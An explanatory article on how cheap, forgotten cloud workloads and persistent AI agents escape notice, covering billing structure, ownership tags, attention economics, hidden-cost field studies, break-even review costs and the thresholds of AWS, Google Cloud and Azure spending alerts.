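# Cost salience: at what monthly price do unattended cloud workloads and AI agents get noticed?

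## What is an unattended workload, and how does its cost appear on a bill?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and network connections over the internet from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or DigitalOcean. A customer can start a server in seconds and pays for it by the hour or the second until somebody deletes it. The monthly charge is one of the main reminders that the server exists.

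A *workload* is any program or resource that runs on rented or owned computers and costs money to keep running, such as the server behind a shop's website. An *unattended workload* is one that nobody is watching or using, whether or not it is still doing work. For example, a backup job that copies a company's files at three every morning is unattended by design.

A *forgotten workload* is an unattended workload that has a roughly steady monthly cost and is left on after its purpose or owner is gone. The usual example is a server that a developer starts for a test and never deletes. *Idle resources*, a glossary entry from the software vendor ManageEngine, lists others, including a database that a team keeps "just in case" after a project ends and disks that remain after the machines that used them are gone.

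A *runaway workload* is one whose cost rises suddenly because of a loop, an error or stolen credentials. Suppose a small program runs whenever a new file arrives in a folder. If it saves its output to the same folder by mistake, each run starts another.

### How a provider builds the bill

To calculate a bill, a cloud provider records how much of each resource a customer used, multiplies each amount by its list price and adds up the results. For example, a public IPv4 address is a number that other machines on the internet use to reach a server. AWS's *Amazon VPC* pricing page lists a price of $0.005 an hour for each address, whether it is in use or idle. Four idle addresses cost 4 × 30 × 24 × $0.005, or $14.40, over a 30-day month.

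*The anatomy of cloud bill shock*, a blog post by the cloud provider Cleura, distinguishes meters that count what a customer has reserved from meters that count what the customer uses. A reserved virtual machine (a server defined in software, several of which can share one physical computer) costs the same per hour at 3% load as at 97%, and a 500-gigabyte disk costs the same empty as full. Charges for data sent out or requests answered depend on future traffic and bugs, so nobody can know them in advance. Cleura says most everyday surprises come from forgotten reservations, while the famous horror stories come mostly from usage meters. Cleura has an interest in this comparison because it sells mainly the reserved kind. Still, the comparison fits the definitions, since a forgotten workload has a steady cost largely because it is billed for what is reserved, whether or not anyone uses it.

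After pricing the usage, the provider groups it, typically by service. A sample in AWS's *Amazon EC2 cost breakdown* (EC2 is AWS's name for its rented virtual machines) puts four machines and their disks on one line of $439.16 a month, at prices that are now old. Each machine accounts for about $110, but a reader can't tell that from the line, and the total would be the same if one of the four had been idle for months.

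Customers who want more detail can usually get it. AWS's *Understand codes for Elastic Load Balancing in billing and usage reports* lists separate codes for the running hours and the capacity units of a load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over several servers. AWS also offers a Cost and Usage Report that customers can break down by hour and, if they choose, by individual resource. Idle addresses have their own code in that report. In AWS's worked example of one hour, a customer had seven addresses in use and two idle, and the two idle ones cost one cent in total. The billing data may well contain evidence of neglect, but it is several clicks below the page customers usually read.

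Providers differ in how much detail they show on the top page of the bill. According to DigitalOcean's *Droplet Pricing*, the company combines the processor, memory and disk of each newer server into a single invoice line, so a customer with three servers can presumably pick out each one.

Larger customers also divide their spending among accounts or projects, often one for each team or purpose. Whether someone notices a workload can therefore depend on which bill they look at, because the workload's *share of bill* (its cost divided by the bill's total) varies. ManageEngine gives the example of a $60 load balancer in a six-figure monthly bill, where its share is at most 0.06%. In a test account with a $300 monthly bill, the same load balancer's share would be 20%.

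### Ownership tags

The standard way to attach a name to a cost is a tag. AWS defines a tag as a label with a key and a value, such as the key "owner" and the value "data team". Customers can also tag resources by application or cost centre, and the cost report then has a column for each tag.

Before an owner's name appears in that column, somebody must create the tag, attach it to the resource and activate it for billing, and the tag can then take up to a day to show up. In an organisation with many accounts, only the central management account has access to the tool for managing billing tags, so an engineer elsewhere can label a server correctly and still not see the label in the cost report. AWS's *Using user-defined cost allocation tags* warns that new tags do not apply to resources created before the tags were, so somebody must add them to older machines. AWS's *Building a cost allocation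 strategy* adds that tags appear in cost reports only from activation onward. AWS's billing manual now lists a way to backfill them, but a backfill cannot supply an owner's name that nobody recorded. The oldest machines are probably the most likely to lack an owner's tag, and their creators have had the most time to leave.

AWS includes both tagged and untagged resources in the report, and the total matches the bill. The untagged costs appear as a sum with no name beside it, which can include the cost of a forgotten server along with everything else that nobody labelled.

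Organisations can fall back on tagging whole accounts. AWS's *Using Account Tags for Cost Allocation* describes tags that apply automatically to all metered usage in an account. AWS reports that a growing number of customers track costs by account because some charges, such as data transfer and support fees, are hard to tag individually. However, an account tag tends to identify a department, so somebody must still find the person responsible.

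### Who sees the cost

In a company, the people who could recognise a useless server are often not the people who see its price. According to Cleura, engineers know which machines are running but never look at the bill, while the finance staff who pay it can't see the machines, so usually nobody is responsible for noticing the waste.

That is the experience of a vendor's staff, and some evidence suggests it doesn't always hold. Feitosa, Penca and colleagues (2023), in *Mining for Cost Awareness in the Infrastructure as Code Artifacts*, searched 152,735 public code repositories containing files for Terraform, a tool for specifying cloud resources in text files. They looked for words such as "bill", "cheap" and "expens" in the notes that developers write when they change code, then read the matches by hand. They found 538 relevant changes in 434 repositories, as well as 208 relevant discussions.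 These show that some developers do think about cost, and that they do more about it than pick cheaper services.

But 434 repositories is about one in 350. The low count is weak evidence that developers are indifferent to cost, since a developer can choose a smaller server without writing a note about it. The larger limitation is that the study covers only resources described in code. A test server that a developer starts by hand leaves no such code, and Cleura warns that reviewers miss these resources.

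A sole user both runs the servers and pays for them, and the sign of the cost that reaches them without looking for it is a card charge. DigitalOcean's *Simple, predictable pricing* says the company typically invoices on the first of each month and automatically charges the card for the previous month's usage. The user can open the invoice or set up an email alert for spending above a chosen amount, but the payment goes through either way. New customers may not see a charge at first, because DigitalOcean gives them $200 of credit for 60 days. A small server started in that period produces no card charge until the credit runs out or expires.

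### What things commonly left on cost

List prices for the resources that people tend to leave running span almost four orders of magnitude. The figures below come from the price pages already named, DigitalOcean's *Reserved IPs Pricing*, *Load Balancers Pricing* and *PostgreSQL Pricing*, and Google Cloud's *All networking pricing*. Where the provider quotes an hourly rate, the monthly cost assumes the resource runs continuously for 30 days. A managed database is one the provider maintains for the customer, and a GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI models.

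| Resource | Provider | List price | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle public address | AWS | $0.005 an hour | $3.60 |
| Idle public address | DigitalOcean | $5 a month | $5 |
| Idle public address | Google Cloud | $0.01 an hour | $7.20 |
| Smallest virtual machine | DigitalOcean | from $4 a month | $4 |
| Load balancer, one node | DigitalOcean | $12 a month | $12 |
| Managed database, one node | DigitalOcean | from $15 a month | $15 |
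| Machine with a small GPU (RTX 4000) | DigitalOcean | $0.76 an hour | $547 |
| Machine with one H100 GPU | DigitalOcean | $4.41 an hour | $3,175 |
| Machine with eight H100 GPUs | DigitalOcean | $35.28 an hour | $25,402 |

An idle AWS address would take about 73 years to cost as much as a single-H100 machine costs in a month. The table has nothing between the $15 database and the $547 GPU machine, but larger ordinary servers and databases fall in that range.

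The three providers charge differently for idle addresses. AWS charges the same for an address whether or not a server is using it. Google Cloud charges twice as much for an unused reserved address as for one on a standard machine. DigitalOcean charges only for unused addresses, so a customer who deletes a server but forgets its reserved address gets a new $5 line on the bill.

These prices also change. DigitalOcean changed its GPU rates in August 2026, citing strong demand in *Upcoming GPU Pricing Updates* (2026), and last verified them on 17 November. It last verified the database price in June 2025. Sayer (2026) reported in *Grand prix* that the French provider OVHcloud raised prices by as much as 87% in 2026 because of component costs, for both existing and new customers. According to Maguire (2026) in *New VPS prices from 1 December*, the hosting company Leaseweb changed its list prices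 for new orders of small virtual servers again on 1 December. A forgotten server can therefore become more expensive even if nothing on it changes.

### The claim under examination

Companies that sell cost-control tools often say that small charges go unnoticed. unusd.cloud's *How small leaks create big expenses*, a 2024 blog post from one such company, describes an invented scenario in which ten developers each leave behind a handful of servers, disks, addresses and other resources. The items add up to $1,080 a month per developer, not the $1,030 given in the post. Despite the title, $830 of that comes from three servers and a database that cost $150 to $280 each, while the forgotten addresses add $7.20. An invented example can't show whether people would overlook a $280 server as easily as a $3.60 address.

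The general idea is that of *cost salience*, or how far a cost stands out to the person who could act on it. The claim built on it has two parts:

1. Cheap workloads persist, while expensive ones get reviewed. If so, a given organisation or household has a *notice threshold*, a monthly cost above which a workload usually gets a review.
2. A *persistent agent* usually falls on the cheap side of that threshold. A persistent agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that keeps running and acts on a schedule without being asked each time.

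Either could be true without the other. Cheap servers might run unnoticed for years while agents are too expensive to overlook, or agents might be cheap but still be noticed quickly for reasons unrelated to money. An agent's cost is also harder to classify than a server's because it can combine a fixed charge for the machine it runs on with a variable charge for the text the model reads and writes. The claim covers only accidental neglect, not spending that people hide on purpose.

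To review a charge, someone first has to notice it, then work out which resource it belongs to, who started that resource and what it is for. After that, someone with the permission and the nerve to switch the resource off can do so. Price affects noticing most directly. A high price also gives people a reason to keep trying to identify the charge, but they need other information, such as a tag, to find out whose server it is.

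A workload can keep running at any of these points. ManageEngine notes that some seemingly idle resources are standby machines for disaster recovery, and advises asking the team that set a resource up before deleting it. If that team no longer exists, the cautious choice is to leave the resource running. Powering off a server may not stop the charges either. DigitalOcean keeps the hardware reserved for powered-off servers and bills for them until the customer destroys them.

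## Why would a low price keep a workload from being noticed?

A workload's charge may be too small to stand out among larger charges that change from month to month. Even if someone sees it, they may decide that finding out what it's for isn't worth the time.

Suppose a company's cloud bill averages $6,000 a month and usually varies by about $300 either way. A forgotten $60 load balancer adds 1%, which the person paying the bill can't distinguish from a slightly busier month. The load balancer also changes the bill only once, when it starts. After that, its cost is part of the total people expect.

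People can also see a small charge and ignore it, however clear the bill is. An engineer might see $5 for an unused address on an itemised invoice and do nothing, because asking around would take half an hour.

A workload's visibility depends on its share of the bill, while the value of reviewing it depends on its cost in dollars. A $500 server is nearly invisible in a bill of $1 million a month, but would easily justify an hour's review. A $5 IP address is half of a hobbyist's $10 bill, but nobody would pay a professional to spend an hour on it. AWS's default rule for alerts on unusual spending uses both measures, with a minimum dollar amount and a minimum percentage.

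### The break-even price

The *break-even price* is the monthly cost at which investigating a workload pays for the time the investigation takes. Let *c* be the cost of investigating, *q* the chance that the workload is waste, *m* the number of months it would otherwise keep running, and *p* its monthly price. The investigation costs *c* whatever it finds. With probability *q* it saves *p* in each of *m* months, so the expected saving is q × m × p. A review therefore pays when

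p > c / (q × m)

For example, if an investigation takes two hours at $75 an hour, c = $150. If one suspicious workload in four is waste and would run for another 12 months, the break-even price is $150 / (0.25 × 12), or $50 a month. These inputs are invented, but the result gives a sense of scale. Everything in the earlier price table except the GPU machines is well below $50 a month, and the cheapest GPU machine is more than $500. Even if every suspicious workload were waste, the break-even price would be $12.50 a month, over three times the cost of an idle AWS address.

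The figure moves a lot with the inputs:

| Situation | Cost per workload | Chance of a saving | Months saved | Break-even price per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $150 | 25% | 12 | $50 |
| Unknown owner, three times the work | $450 | 25% | 12 | $150 |
| Unknown owner, and half the waste stays on anyway | $450 | 12.5% | 12 | $300 |
| Sole user who remembers the server | $15 | 25% | 12 | $5 |
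| Automated clean-up | $6 | 25% | 12 | $2 |
| Automated clean-up, with a risk of mistakes | $36 | 25% | 12 | $12 |
| Starting example, but the server would run for five years | $150 | 25% | 60 | $10 |

When nobody knows who owns a workload, the break-even price is higher, partly because somebody must spend longer searching for the owner. The search may also fail, or nobody may be willing to switch the machine off, and then the company has paid for an investigation and still has the server.

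Automation lowers the price by replacing most of the staff time with a script, but a script can switch off something that people need. The table's $36 includes $30 per workload for a 1% chance of causing a $3,000 outage, so the possible damage adds much more to the cost than the labour does.

The last row shows a problem with judging a forgotten workload by its monthly price. A review saves more the longer the workload would otherwise run, but the person looking at the bill doesn't know how long that is. Someone who assumes a $20-a-month server will run for one year will ignore it, even when it would run for five.

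The break-even price, at which a review would be worthwhile, is also different from the notice threshold, at which people usually carry one out. The two would match only if people saw every charge, estimated the inputs correctly and acted on the answer.

### Rational inattention

In *Rational Inattention*, the economist Christopher Sims (2006) treats a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, like an internet connection that can carry only so many bits a second. People have far more relevant information in front of them than they can use, so they have to choose what to process. On this view, ignoring a $5 charge can be a reasonable use of attention, even if the $5 turns out to be wasted.

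Sims also distinguishes information that is freely available but goes unused from information that somebody must investigate to obtain. An investor can read share prices in a newspaper with almost no effort, but has to interview experts to learn whether a company's technology works. Similarly, the price of a load balancer is already on the bill or in the cost report, but somebody has to investigate whether anything still depends on it. That may take anywhere from a minute to two weeks, even though the answer is a single yes or no.

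According to a later review, *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), the theory predicts that people give more attention to a quantity when more is at stake and when it is more volatile. The second prediction suggests that a forgotten server with a steady bill gets less attention than a service with the same average cost and an unpredictable bill. The theory also allows for a person to consider only one action if getting information takes enough effort, or if they are confident enough beforehand. For a cloud customer, that action could be paying the bill as usual.

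Much of the evidence fits the idea that people allocate attention rationally. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a survey in New Zealand in which managers had more accurate views of the economy when they expected to change their prices soon or faced more competitors. But they also report that investors log in to their accounts less often after the market falls, which looks more like avoiding bad news. A customer who dreads a larger cloud bill might also leave it unopened, so a higher cost may not always attract more attention.

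### Field studies of less visible costs

The three best-known field studies of hidden costs measure what people do when a cost remains but becomes harder to see, though none of them involves cloud computing.

Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, ran an experiment in a supermarket in Northern California. The shelf prices left out a 7.375% sales tax, which the store added at the till. For three weeks in early 2006, the researchers put an extra tag showing the price with tax under about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. They compared sales of these products with sales of untagged toiletries in the same store and of toiletries in two similar stores nearby.

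Sales of the tagged products fell by about 8% relative to the others, although customers paid the same prices as before. Chetty and colleagues used this drop, and how sales of these products usually respond to price, to estimate that shoppers normally respond to a 10% tax as they would to a 3.5% price rise.

The shoppers knew about the tax but didn't use that knowledge when choosing what to buy. Of 91 customers surveyed at the entrance, 75% gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer correctly identified whether a product was taxable for seven of eight products.

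The 750 new tags might have driven some shoppers away for other reasons, so Chetty and colleagues also looked at beer sales across US states from 1970 to 2003. Beer carries one tax that is included in the shelf price and, in most states, another that the shop adds at the till. Increases in the included tax reduced beer drinking far more than similar increases in the added one. The gap remained after three years, which suggests that people don't learn to notice a hidden cost just because they keep paying it.

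Electronic tolls hide a cost at the moment of payment, because the operator deducts the toll automatically instead of the driver handing over cash. Finkelstein's *E-ZTAX* tracked tolls at 123 US roads, bridges and tunnels as electronic payment spread. She estimates that once about 60% of payments were electronic, tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would have been with cash alone. Traffic also became less responsive to toll changes, and operators became less reluctant to raise tolls in election years.

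Finkelstein also surveyed 214 drivers who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show. When asked what toll they had paid that day, 62% of electronic payers said they didn't know and guessed only when pressed, compared with 2% of cash payers. The amount given was wrong for 85% of electronic payers and 31% of cash payers. Error rates were similar among regular users of the Hudson River crossings, where a separate survey found that 83% of electronic payers and 40% of cash payers got the toll wrong.

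People can lose track of a cost without believing it is small, though. Electronic payers in Massachusetts who guessed their toll wrong guessed $1.33 too high on average, when the average toll was about $1.15.

The closest parallel to a monthly cloud charge is automatic payment of electricity bills. In *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, Sexton (2015) found that enrolling in automatic payment raised household electricity use by 4.0% and commercial use by as much as 8.1%. He compared the change in customers' use after they enrolled with the change among customers who hadn't enrolled. The data came from the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper and covered 1994 to 2010, with more than 14 million monthly household records and 3 million commercial ones (Duke Today, *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment*, 2015).

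The commercial result suggests that businesses don't necessarily watch their bills more closely than households do. But only 3.4% of the commercial records came from customers on automatic payment, and those customers may not be typical. They also chose to enrol, and other things may have changed when they did. A before-and-after comparison removes only lasting differences between customers. If a shop signed up in the same month that it installed a second freezer, the freezer's electricity use might be mistaken for an effect of automatic payment.

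Automatic payment may not be the only reason these customers don't check what they are charged. Sexton told Duke Today that for many people it may not be worth the time to pay attention to electricity prices, whether they have a display at home or a bill in the mail. He suggested making customers click once a month to approve the payment, which would show them the cost and take almost none of their time. DigitalOcean charges the customer's card automatically, without asking for this approval.

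All three studies concern how much people buy of something they want, so they are an imperfect guide to forgotten workloads. Chetty and colleagues calculate that a shopper who spends $1,000 on a product and ignores a 10% tax on it might lose only $5. The shopper buys somewhat too much, but the extra purchases are worth nearly what they cost. Someone who ignores a useless $100 server loses the whole $100, so overlooking the server is harder to justify than overlooking a $100 sales tax.

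### Why companies leave idle machines on

The software company VMware argues in an undated blog post that, for most companies, reclaiming inactive machines by hand costs more than the machines are worth, so staff rarely do it. VMware was selling software to automate this work.

But VMware's own example contradicts it. A customer has 1,000 virtual machines, of which 100 are inactive and cost over $120,000 a year in extra equipment. Staff spend three hours on each inactive machine to identify it, notify the owner, keep track and notify the owner again. That takes 37 working days and about $17,000 of labour, which is one-seventh of the saving.

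In the formula, labour is $170 per machine and each machine costs about $100 a month. If all 100 machines are waste, the break-even price over a year is about $14 a month. If staff had to investigate four machines to find each useless one, the break-even price would still be only $57 a month. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because switching off a machine on hardware the company already owns saves money only if the company would otherwise have bought more. Even so, the numbers don't support the claim that reclaiming costs more than it saves.

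VMware concedes that the saving probably justifies the expense, but says most companies neglect the work because they lack the spare operations staff to do it more than once a year, if at all. That is plausible, but the company in the example would be right to leave the machines alone only if each of the 300 hours were worth more than $400 on other work. It seems more likely that the money saved would go to one budget while the hours came out of another, or that nobody was responsible for the job. A workload can therefore cost well over its break-even price without anyone reviewing it.

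Kim, Zeng and colleagues, from IBM and the University of Virginia, write in *iCSI* that the owners of inactive machines generally have no strong incentive to delete them. Customers of a public cloud can see what it costs them to leave a machine on. In a private cloud, where a company runs its own shared computers for its staff, an employee may not feel that cost so directly, and even a large machine can seem free. The price that matters is then the one seen by the person who could delete the machine, which may be far below what the company pays.

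Idle machines are also hard to identify. According to Kim and colleagues, virus scans and software updates can make an abandoned machine look busy, while a machine someone is using to edit text can look almost unused. VMware reports that lists of inactive machines include so many the business still needs that administrators can't pick out the useless ones. A cluttered list lowers *q* in the formula, which raises the break-even price.

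To make better lists, Kim and colleagues built a system that classifies machines as active or inactive based on what they are for, who logs in, what they connect to and how busy they are. IBM used it on more than 750 machines, and its classifications were 90% accurate. At that rate it would get about 75 of 750 wrong, so it makes sense that it recommends actions such as suspending a machine but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers tested the software but not the owners' motives, so their explanation of why people leave machines on is informed opinion, as is VMware's.

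### Is there a sharp threshold?

The field studies show that people respond less to costs they don't see, but not that people ignore everything below some dollar amount and review everything above it. Researchers have to vary the size of a cost to find out whether larger costs get more attention.

*Attention Variation and Welfare* (Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, 2018) reports an online shopping experiment with 2,998 people. Participants made some decisions with their normal local sales tax and others with three times that rate. On average, they treated the normal tax as if it were a quarter of its true size, and the tripled tax as if it were just under half. They paid more attention when more was at stake, but the increase seems to have been gradual.

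Not every experiment finds that attention rises with the size of a tax. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones note that Feldman and colleagues (2015) found no statistically significant difference in attention between an 8% and a 22% tax, although the 2015 study's margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found.

The chance of being noticed can rise gradually with price on average even if each organisation has a sharp threshold. Suppose one company reviews everything above $20 a month, another everything above $100 and a third everything above $1,000. Across many such companies, the chance of a review would rise smoothly with price. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones make the same point about shoppers, whose combined behaviour would show a sharp break only if they all began to notice the tax at the same level. They also found large differences between individuals.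 A particular organisation or household may therefore have a notice threshold, but a single dollar figure for everyone is unlikely.

Morrison and Taubinsky (2023), in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, found that some shoppers consistently underreact to hidden taxes while others overreact, and that higher stakes reduce both errors. If the same is true of cloud bills, some people will spend an afternoon tracking down a $4 server, and a few cheap workloads will be noticed at prices far too low to justify the effort.

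A single review can also cover many cheap workloads. Suppose an organisation has 200 suspicious workloads at $10 a month each, far below the $50 in the starting example. If a review costs $1,500 to organise plus $15 per workload, the total is $4,500. If a quarter of the workloads are waste and would run for another year, removing them saves $6,000. With only 50 workloads, the review would cost $2,250 and save $1,500. A large organisation can therefore have good reason to remove a $10 server that a small one would sensibly leave alone.

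Reviewing many items together saves work only if the items can share some of it. In VMware's example they can't, because each machine takes three hours however many there are. Idle public IP addresses are much better suited to a joint review, since AWS already gives them their own code in its detailed cost report. One address at $3.60 a month is easy to miss and hardly worth an email, but a company with 500 of them can total them on a single line, at $1,800 a month.

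## At what spending levels do billing alerts fire?

Billing tools can warn a customer who isn't reading the bill. An *anomaly alert* goes out automatically when spending departs from the pattern the tool has learned. A *budget alert* goes out when spending reaches a set share of a preset budget. A *spend cap* stops the service when spending reaches a limit.

By default, AWS sends an anomaly alert only if a customer's spending exceeds the expected amount by at least $100 and by more than 40%. A forgotten server that costs $50 a month will probably never trigger an alert. One that costs $3,000 a month may not either, if the customer already spends enough on similar machines.

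### How AWS detects unusual spending

AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is a free tool that, in its default set-up, tracks a customer's spending on each AWS service separately. AWS's user guide and AWS's answers to common questions describe how it works:

1. The tool estimates normal spending on a service from the customer's history, allowing for weekly and monthly patterns and for natural growth. If the customer has only just started using the service, the tool needs 10 days of history before it can detect an anomaly there.
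2. About three times a day, after AWS has processed new billing data, the tool looks for unusual increases. The data can be up to 24 hours behind.
3. When the tool finds an increase, it subtracts expected spending from actual spending to get the excess. It keeps adding to that total for as long as the anomaly lasts.
4. If the excess is at least $100 and more than 40% of expected spending, AWS includes the anomaly in a daily email. Smaller anomalies appear only on a page in the billing console.

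AWS's set-up guide has a sample alert for a customer who spent $1,301 when the tool expected $300. The excess is $1,001, or 334% of expected spending, so it easily passes both tests.

AWS compiles the email at midnight UTC from the anomalies it detected the day before. The cost data is also late, so an email about a cost that starts on Monday morning may not arrive until Wednesday, however large the cost is. If the anomaly continues, AWS keeps reporting it, so a customer who misses one email may see the next.

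AWS says it chose the two thresholds, which customers can change, to produce useful alerts "without overwhelming customers with alerts on potentially insignificant amounts". The thresholds reflect a judgement about how much email customers will tolerate, so they aren't evidence of what spending customers would notice on their own.

This default applies only to customers who started using Cost Explorer, AWS's tool for viewing spending, on or after 27 March 2023 and who have a standalone account or the management account of an organisation (AWS, 2023). Customers who already used Cost Explorer have to set up the monitoring and emails themselves, and those who have never enabled it can't use anomaly detection. The default email goes to the account's main registered address, which in a company may belong to someone who knows nothing about the servers.

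The 2023 announcement describes the $100 as a minimum for actual spending, but the later answers apply it to the anomaly's cost impact. AWS's *Impact* reference page defines cost impact as the cumulative difference between actual and expected spending, and the examples below use that definition.

### Three new costs under the default rule

Suppose a customer starts a server that costs *p* dollars a month and leaves it running. Each day adds p / 30 dollars to the excess. If the tool treats the cost as unusual for *d* days, the excess comes to p × d / 30, which reaches $100 only if

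p ≥ 3,000 / d

The percentage, by contrast, stays at the server's cost divided by what the customer would otherwise have spent on the service, because both amounts add up day by day.

A new $50-a-month server adds $1.67 a day, so the excess reaches $100 only if the tool keeps counting that $1.67 as unusual for 60 days. And the server passes the 40% test only if the customer's other spending on the service is below $125 a month.

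A server that costs $300 a month adds $10 a day to the bill, or $100 after 10 days. For a customer who otherwise spends only $200 a month on the service, that is 150% above usual spending. The customer should get an email a day or two later if the tool still treats the cost as unusual by then.

If the customer already spends $10,000 a month on the service, the same $300 server adds only 3%, so AWS sends no email, however long the server runs. A new cost on that service would have to exceed $4,000 a month to pass the 40% test.

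The table adds two of the GPU machines priced earlier, using DigitalOcean's prices for scale:

| New monthly cost | Other monthly spending on the service | Excess | Days to reach $100 | Email by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100 | 50% | 60 | Very unlikely |
| $300 | $200 | 150% | 10 | If the cost still counts as unusual after 10 days |
| $547 | $200 | 274% | 6 | Likely |
| $300 | $10,000 | 3% | 10 | No |
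| $3,175 | $10,000 | 32% | 1 | No |

The examples assume that the customer already uses the service. If the $300 server is the customer's first, the tool can't detect anything for 10 days. By then, its only history is the cost of that server, so the cost probably looks normal. It's also unclear how the 40% test would work, because AWS can't calculate a percentage when expected spending is zero and shows "N/A" instead.

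### When does a new cost become normal?

The examples depend on *d*, the number of days a steady new cost counts as unusual. AWS's user guide and answers don't give a value for *d*. AWS's *Preview*, the tool's launch post, describes thresholds that adjust continuously as a customer's spending changes. AWS (2025) announced in July that the tool now distinguishes one-time costs from recurring ones.

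AWS (2025) announced in November that the tool now compares costs from the latest 24 hours with those from the same period on previous days. After a server has run for a week, those previous days include its cost, so the tool seems likely to stop flagging a steady cost within days or weeks, although AWS doesn't explain how much weight each day gets.

*What AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is good at and what it's not* (Kodaka, 2026) describes a small test in which a private network connection in an AWS account began to cost $4 to $5 a day on 9 March. Kodaka had set the alert threshold at $20, with no percentage threshold. The tool detected the anomaly but sent no alert until 16 March, when the excess spending had reached $28.99. The excess should have passed $20 by the fifth day, so the late data and the daily email probably account for the other two or three days. At the same rate, the excess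 would have taken 20 to 25 days to reach AWS's default threshold of $100.

Kodaka deleted the connection on 16 March, but the alerts continued until 20 March. Kodaka concludes that the tool then learned the new pattern and would eventually have treated the cost as normal if the connection had stayed. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, since the alerts might have stopped because the cost had gone.

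The test suggests that a steady cost can count as unusual for at least a week. If it stopped counting as unusual after a week, the smallest steady cost that could trigger AWS's default email would be about $430 a month. With two weeks it would be about $215, and with 30 days, $100. Apart from the GPU machines, everything priced earlier costs far less than $100 a month.

### Why an expensive workload can cause no anomaly

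Anomaly alerts react to changes in spending, so they miss a forgotten workload that costs the same as before. If a team runs a $2,000-a-month database for a year and then moves to other work without deleting it, no anomaly alert will fire, because the $2,000 has been part of normal spending for months. Kodaka lists this kind of steady waste among the tool's weaknesses.

A decrease in one cost can also hide an increase in another. AWS gives the example of a customer whose storage costs jump while server costs fall by the same amount. A monitor that tracks each service detects the jump, but one that tracks only the account total doesn't. The same can happen within a service. If one engineer starts a $300 test server and forgets it in the same week that another deletes a $300 server, total server spending stays the same.

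The rule works much better for a runaway workload. A loop that costs $200 a day reaches $100 within the first day, and on a small bill it also far exceeds the 40% threshold. The customer might still spend $400 or more before the email arrives.

Someone who receives the email still has to find the resource responsible for the charge. According to Kodaka, the alert names the service, account, region and type of usage, but not the individual machine or connection. In an account with 80 servers, the recipient would have many machines to check.

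### Anomaly alerts at Google Cloud and Microsoft

Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* and Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* describe similar tools with different rules. A subscription in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is the equivalent of an AWS account.

| | AWS | Google Cloud, standard | Google Cloud, early AI alerts | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
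| What the tool tracks | Spending on each service | Spending on each project | Estimated daily cost of each AI service | Total usage in each subscription |
| Typical delay | Up to 24 hours, plus the wait for the daily email | Next day | 20 to 40 minutes | 36 hours after the day ends |
| Default threshold | $100 and 40% | Depends on the customer's past usage | Google sets it, and customers can't change it | Outside the range that the model forecasts |
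| Email without any set-up? | Only for newer Cost Explorer customers | Yes, to billing administrators | Yes, to billing administrators | No |

Google Cloud automatically sets a minimum cost and a minimum percentage for alerts based on each customer's usage. A billing administrator can replace them with other figures, such as $200 and 20%. A customer with a small bill presumably gets a lower threshold than a large company. If so, a $50 server would be more likely to trigger an alert on a small Google Cloud account than under AWS's fixed minimum of $100.

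Google Cloud also calculates these costs before subtracting promotional credits, so a new customer could get an alert while free credit still covers the whole bill.

The early alerts for AI services are faster because they use estimated costs instead of waiting for final billing data. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced them as a preview on 28 July. They cover Google's AI models and agent platform, as well as Cloud Run, which runs customers' own programs. The speed helps most with runaway workloads. It doesn't help detect an agent that has run at a steady cost for months, because there is no change between yesterday's cost and today's.

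Azure compares each day's total cost with a forecast based on the previous 60 days. Microsoft publishes no dollar minimum, so a small but very unusual cost could count as an anomaly. A new server that costs $10 a day would stand out in a subscription that always costs $10 a day, but probably not in one that costs $1,000 a day. Customers have to open the cost analysis page to see an anomaly unless somebody has created an alert rule, in which case Azure sends only one email for each anomaly. These details come from the China edition of Microsoft's Azure guide, but Microsoft (2022) describes adding the alert by hand on its worldwide service too.

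Azure's tool also detects drops in spending. When a project ends, usage-based charges often fall even if the servers stay on, so the tool might flag a workload that was left running. A workload with only fixed charges would cause no such drop.

People who read the cost pages themselves can also miss steady costs. In an example from Microsoft's guide, the cost of a group of resources rose from about $4.56 to $30.22 a day in the summer of 2021, after a more expensive network gateway replaced a cheaper one. The default view for March 2022 shows nothing unusual, and the increase appears only when the reader switches to a full year of data.

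### Budget alerts

Budget alerts fire when spending reaches an amount someone has chosen, so they can catch a workload whose cost has been steady for years if that amount is low enough.

The company from earlier spends $6,000 a month, give or take $300. If it sets a budget of $7,000 with an alert at 100%, neither a forgotten $60 load balancer nor a $500 server will trigger it. An alert at 80%, or $5,600, will fire practically every month, and the staff will soon learn to ignore it.

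A sole user can choose a budget more easily. If someone expects to pay $5 a month and sets a $10 budget, a forgotten $12 load balancer will trigger an alert in its first full month and every month after that. This works because the user knows roughly what the bill should be and the new cost is a large share of it.

A budget can also include old waste. If the company chose $7,000 based on last year's bills, that amount already covers any server that was idle last year. Separate budgets for small projects help, but somebody has to choose a sensible amount for each one.

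Delays in billing data also slow down budget tools. AWS customers can attach an automatic action to a budget, such as restricting what an account can do. But the action doesn't run until AWS next refreshes the budget's figures, so someone with a stolen key could keep spending for hours, a practitioner warns in InfoQ (2026). Costs appear in AWS's billing data about a day after the usage, according to the same article, so some teams also set alerts on the usage itself.

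### Spend caps

Google Cloud introduced spend caps as a preview in July 2026. A customer sets a monthly amount for one service in one project, and Google Cloud emails administrators and project owners at 50%, 80% and 100% of it. At 100%, it also blocks further paid usage, even if nobody has read the emails, but doesn't delete anything. For AI services, Nambi says the block takes effect within minutes. The block stays in place until someone lifts it manually.

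The caps cover the same few services as the early alerts. These don't include ordinary virtual machines, so a cap can't stop a typical forgotten server. Even after a cap blocks usage, customers still owe any fixed fees they have committed to pay.

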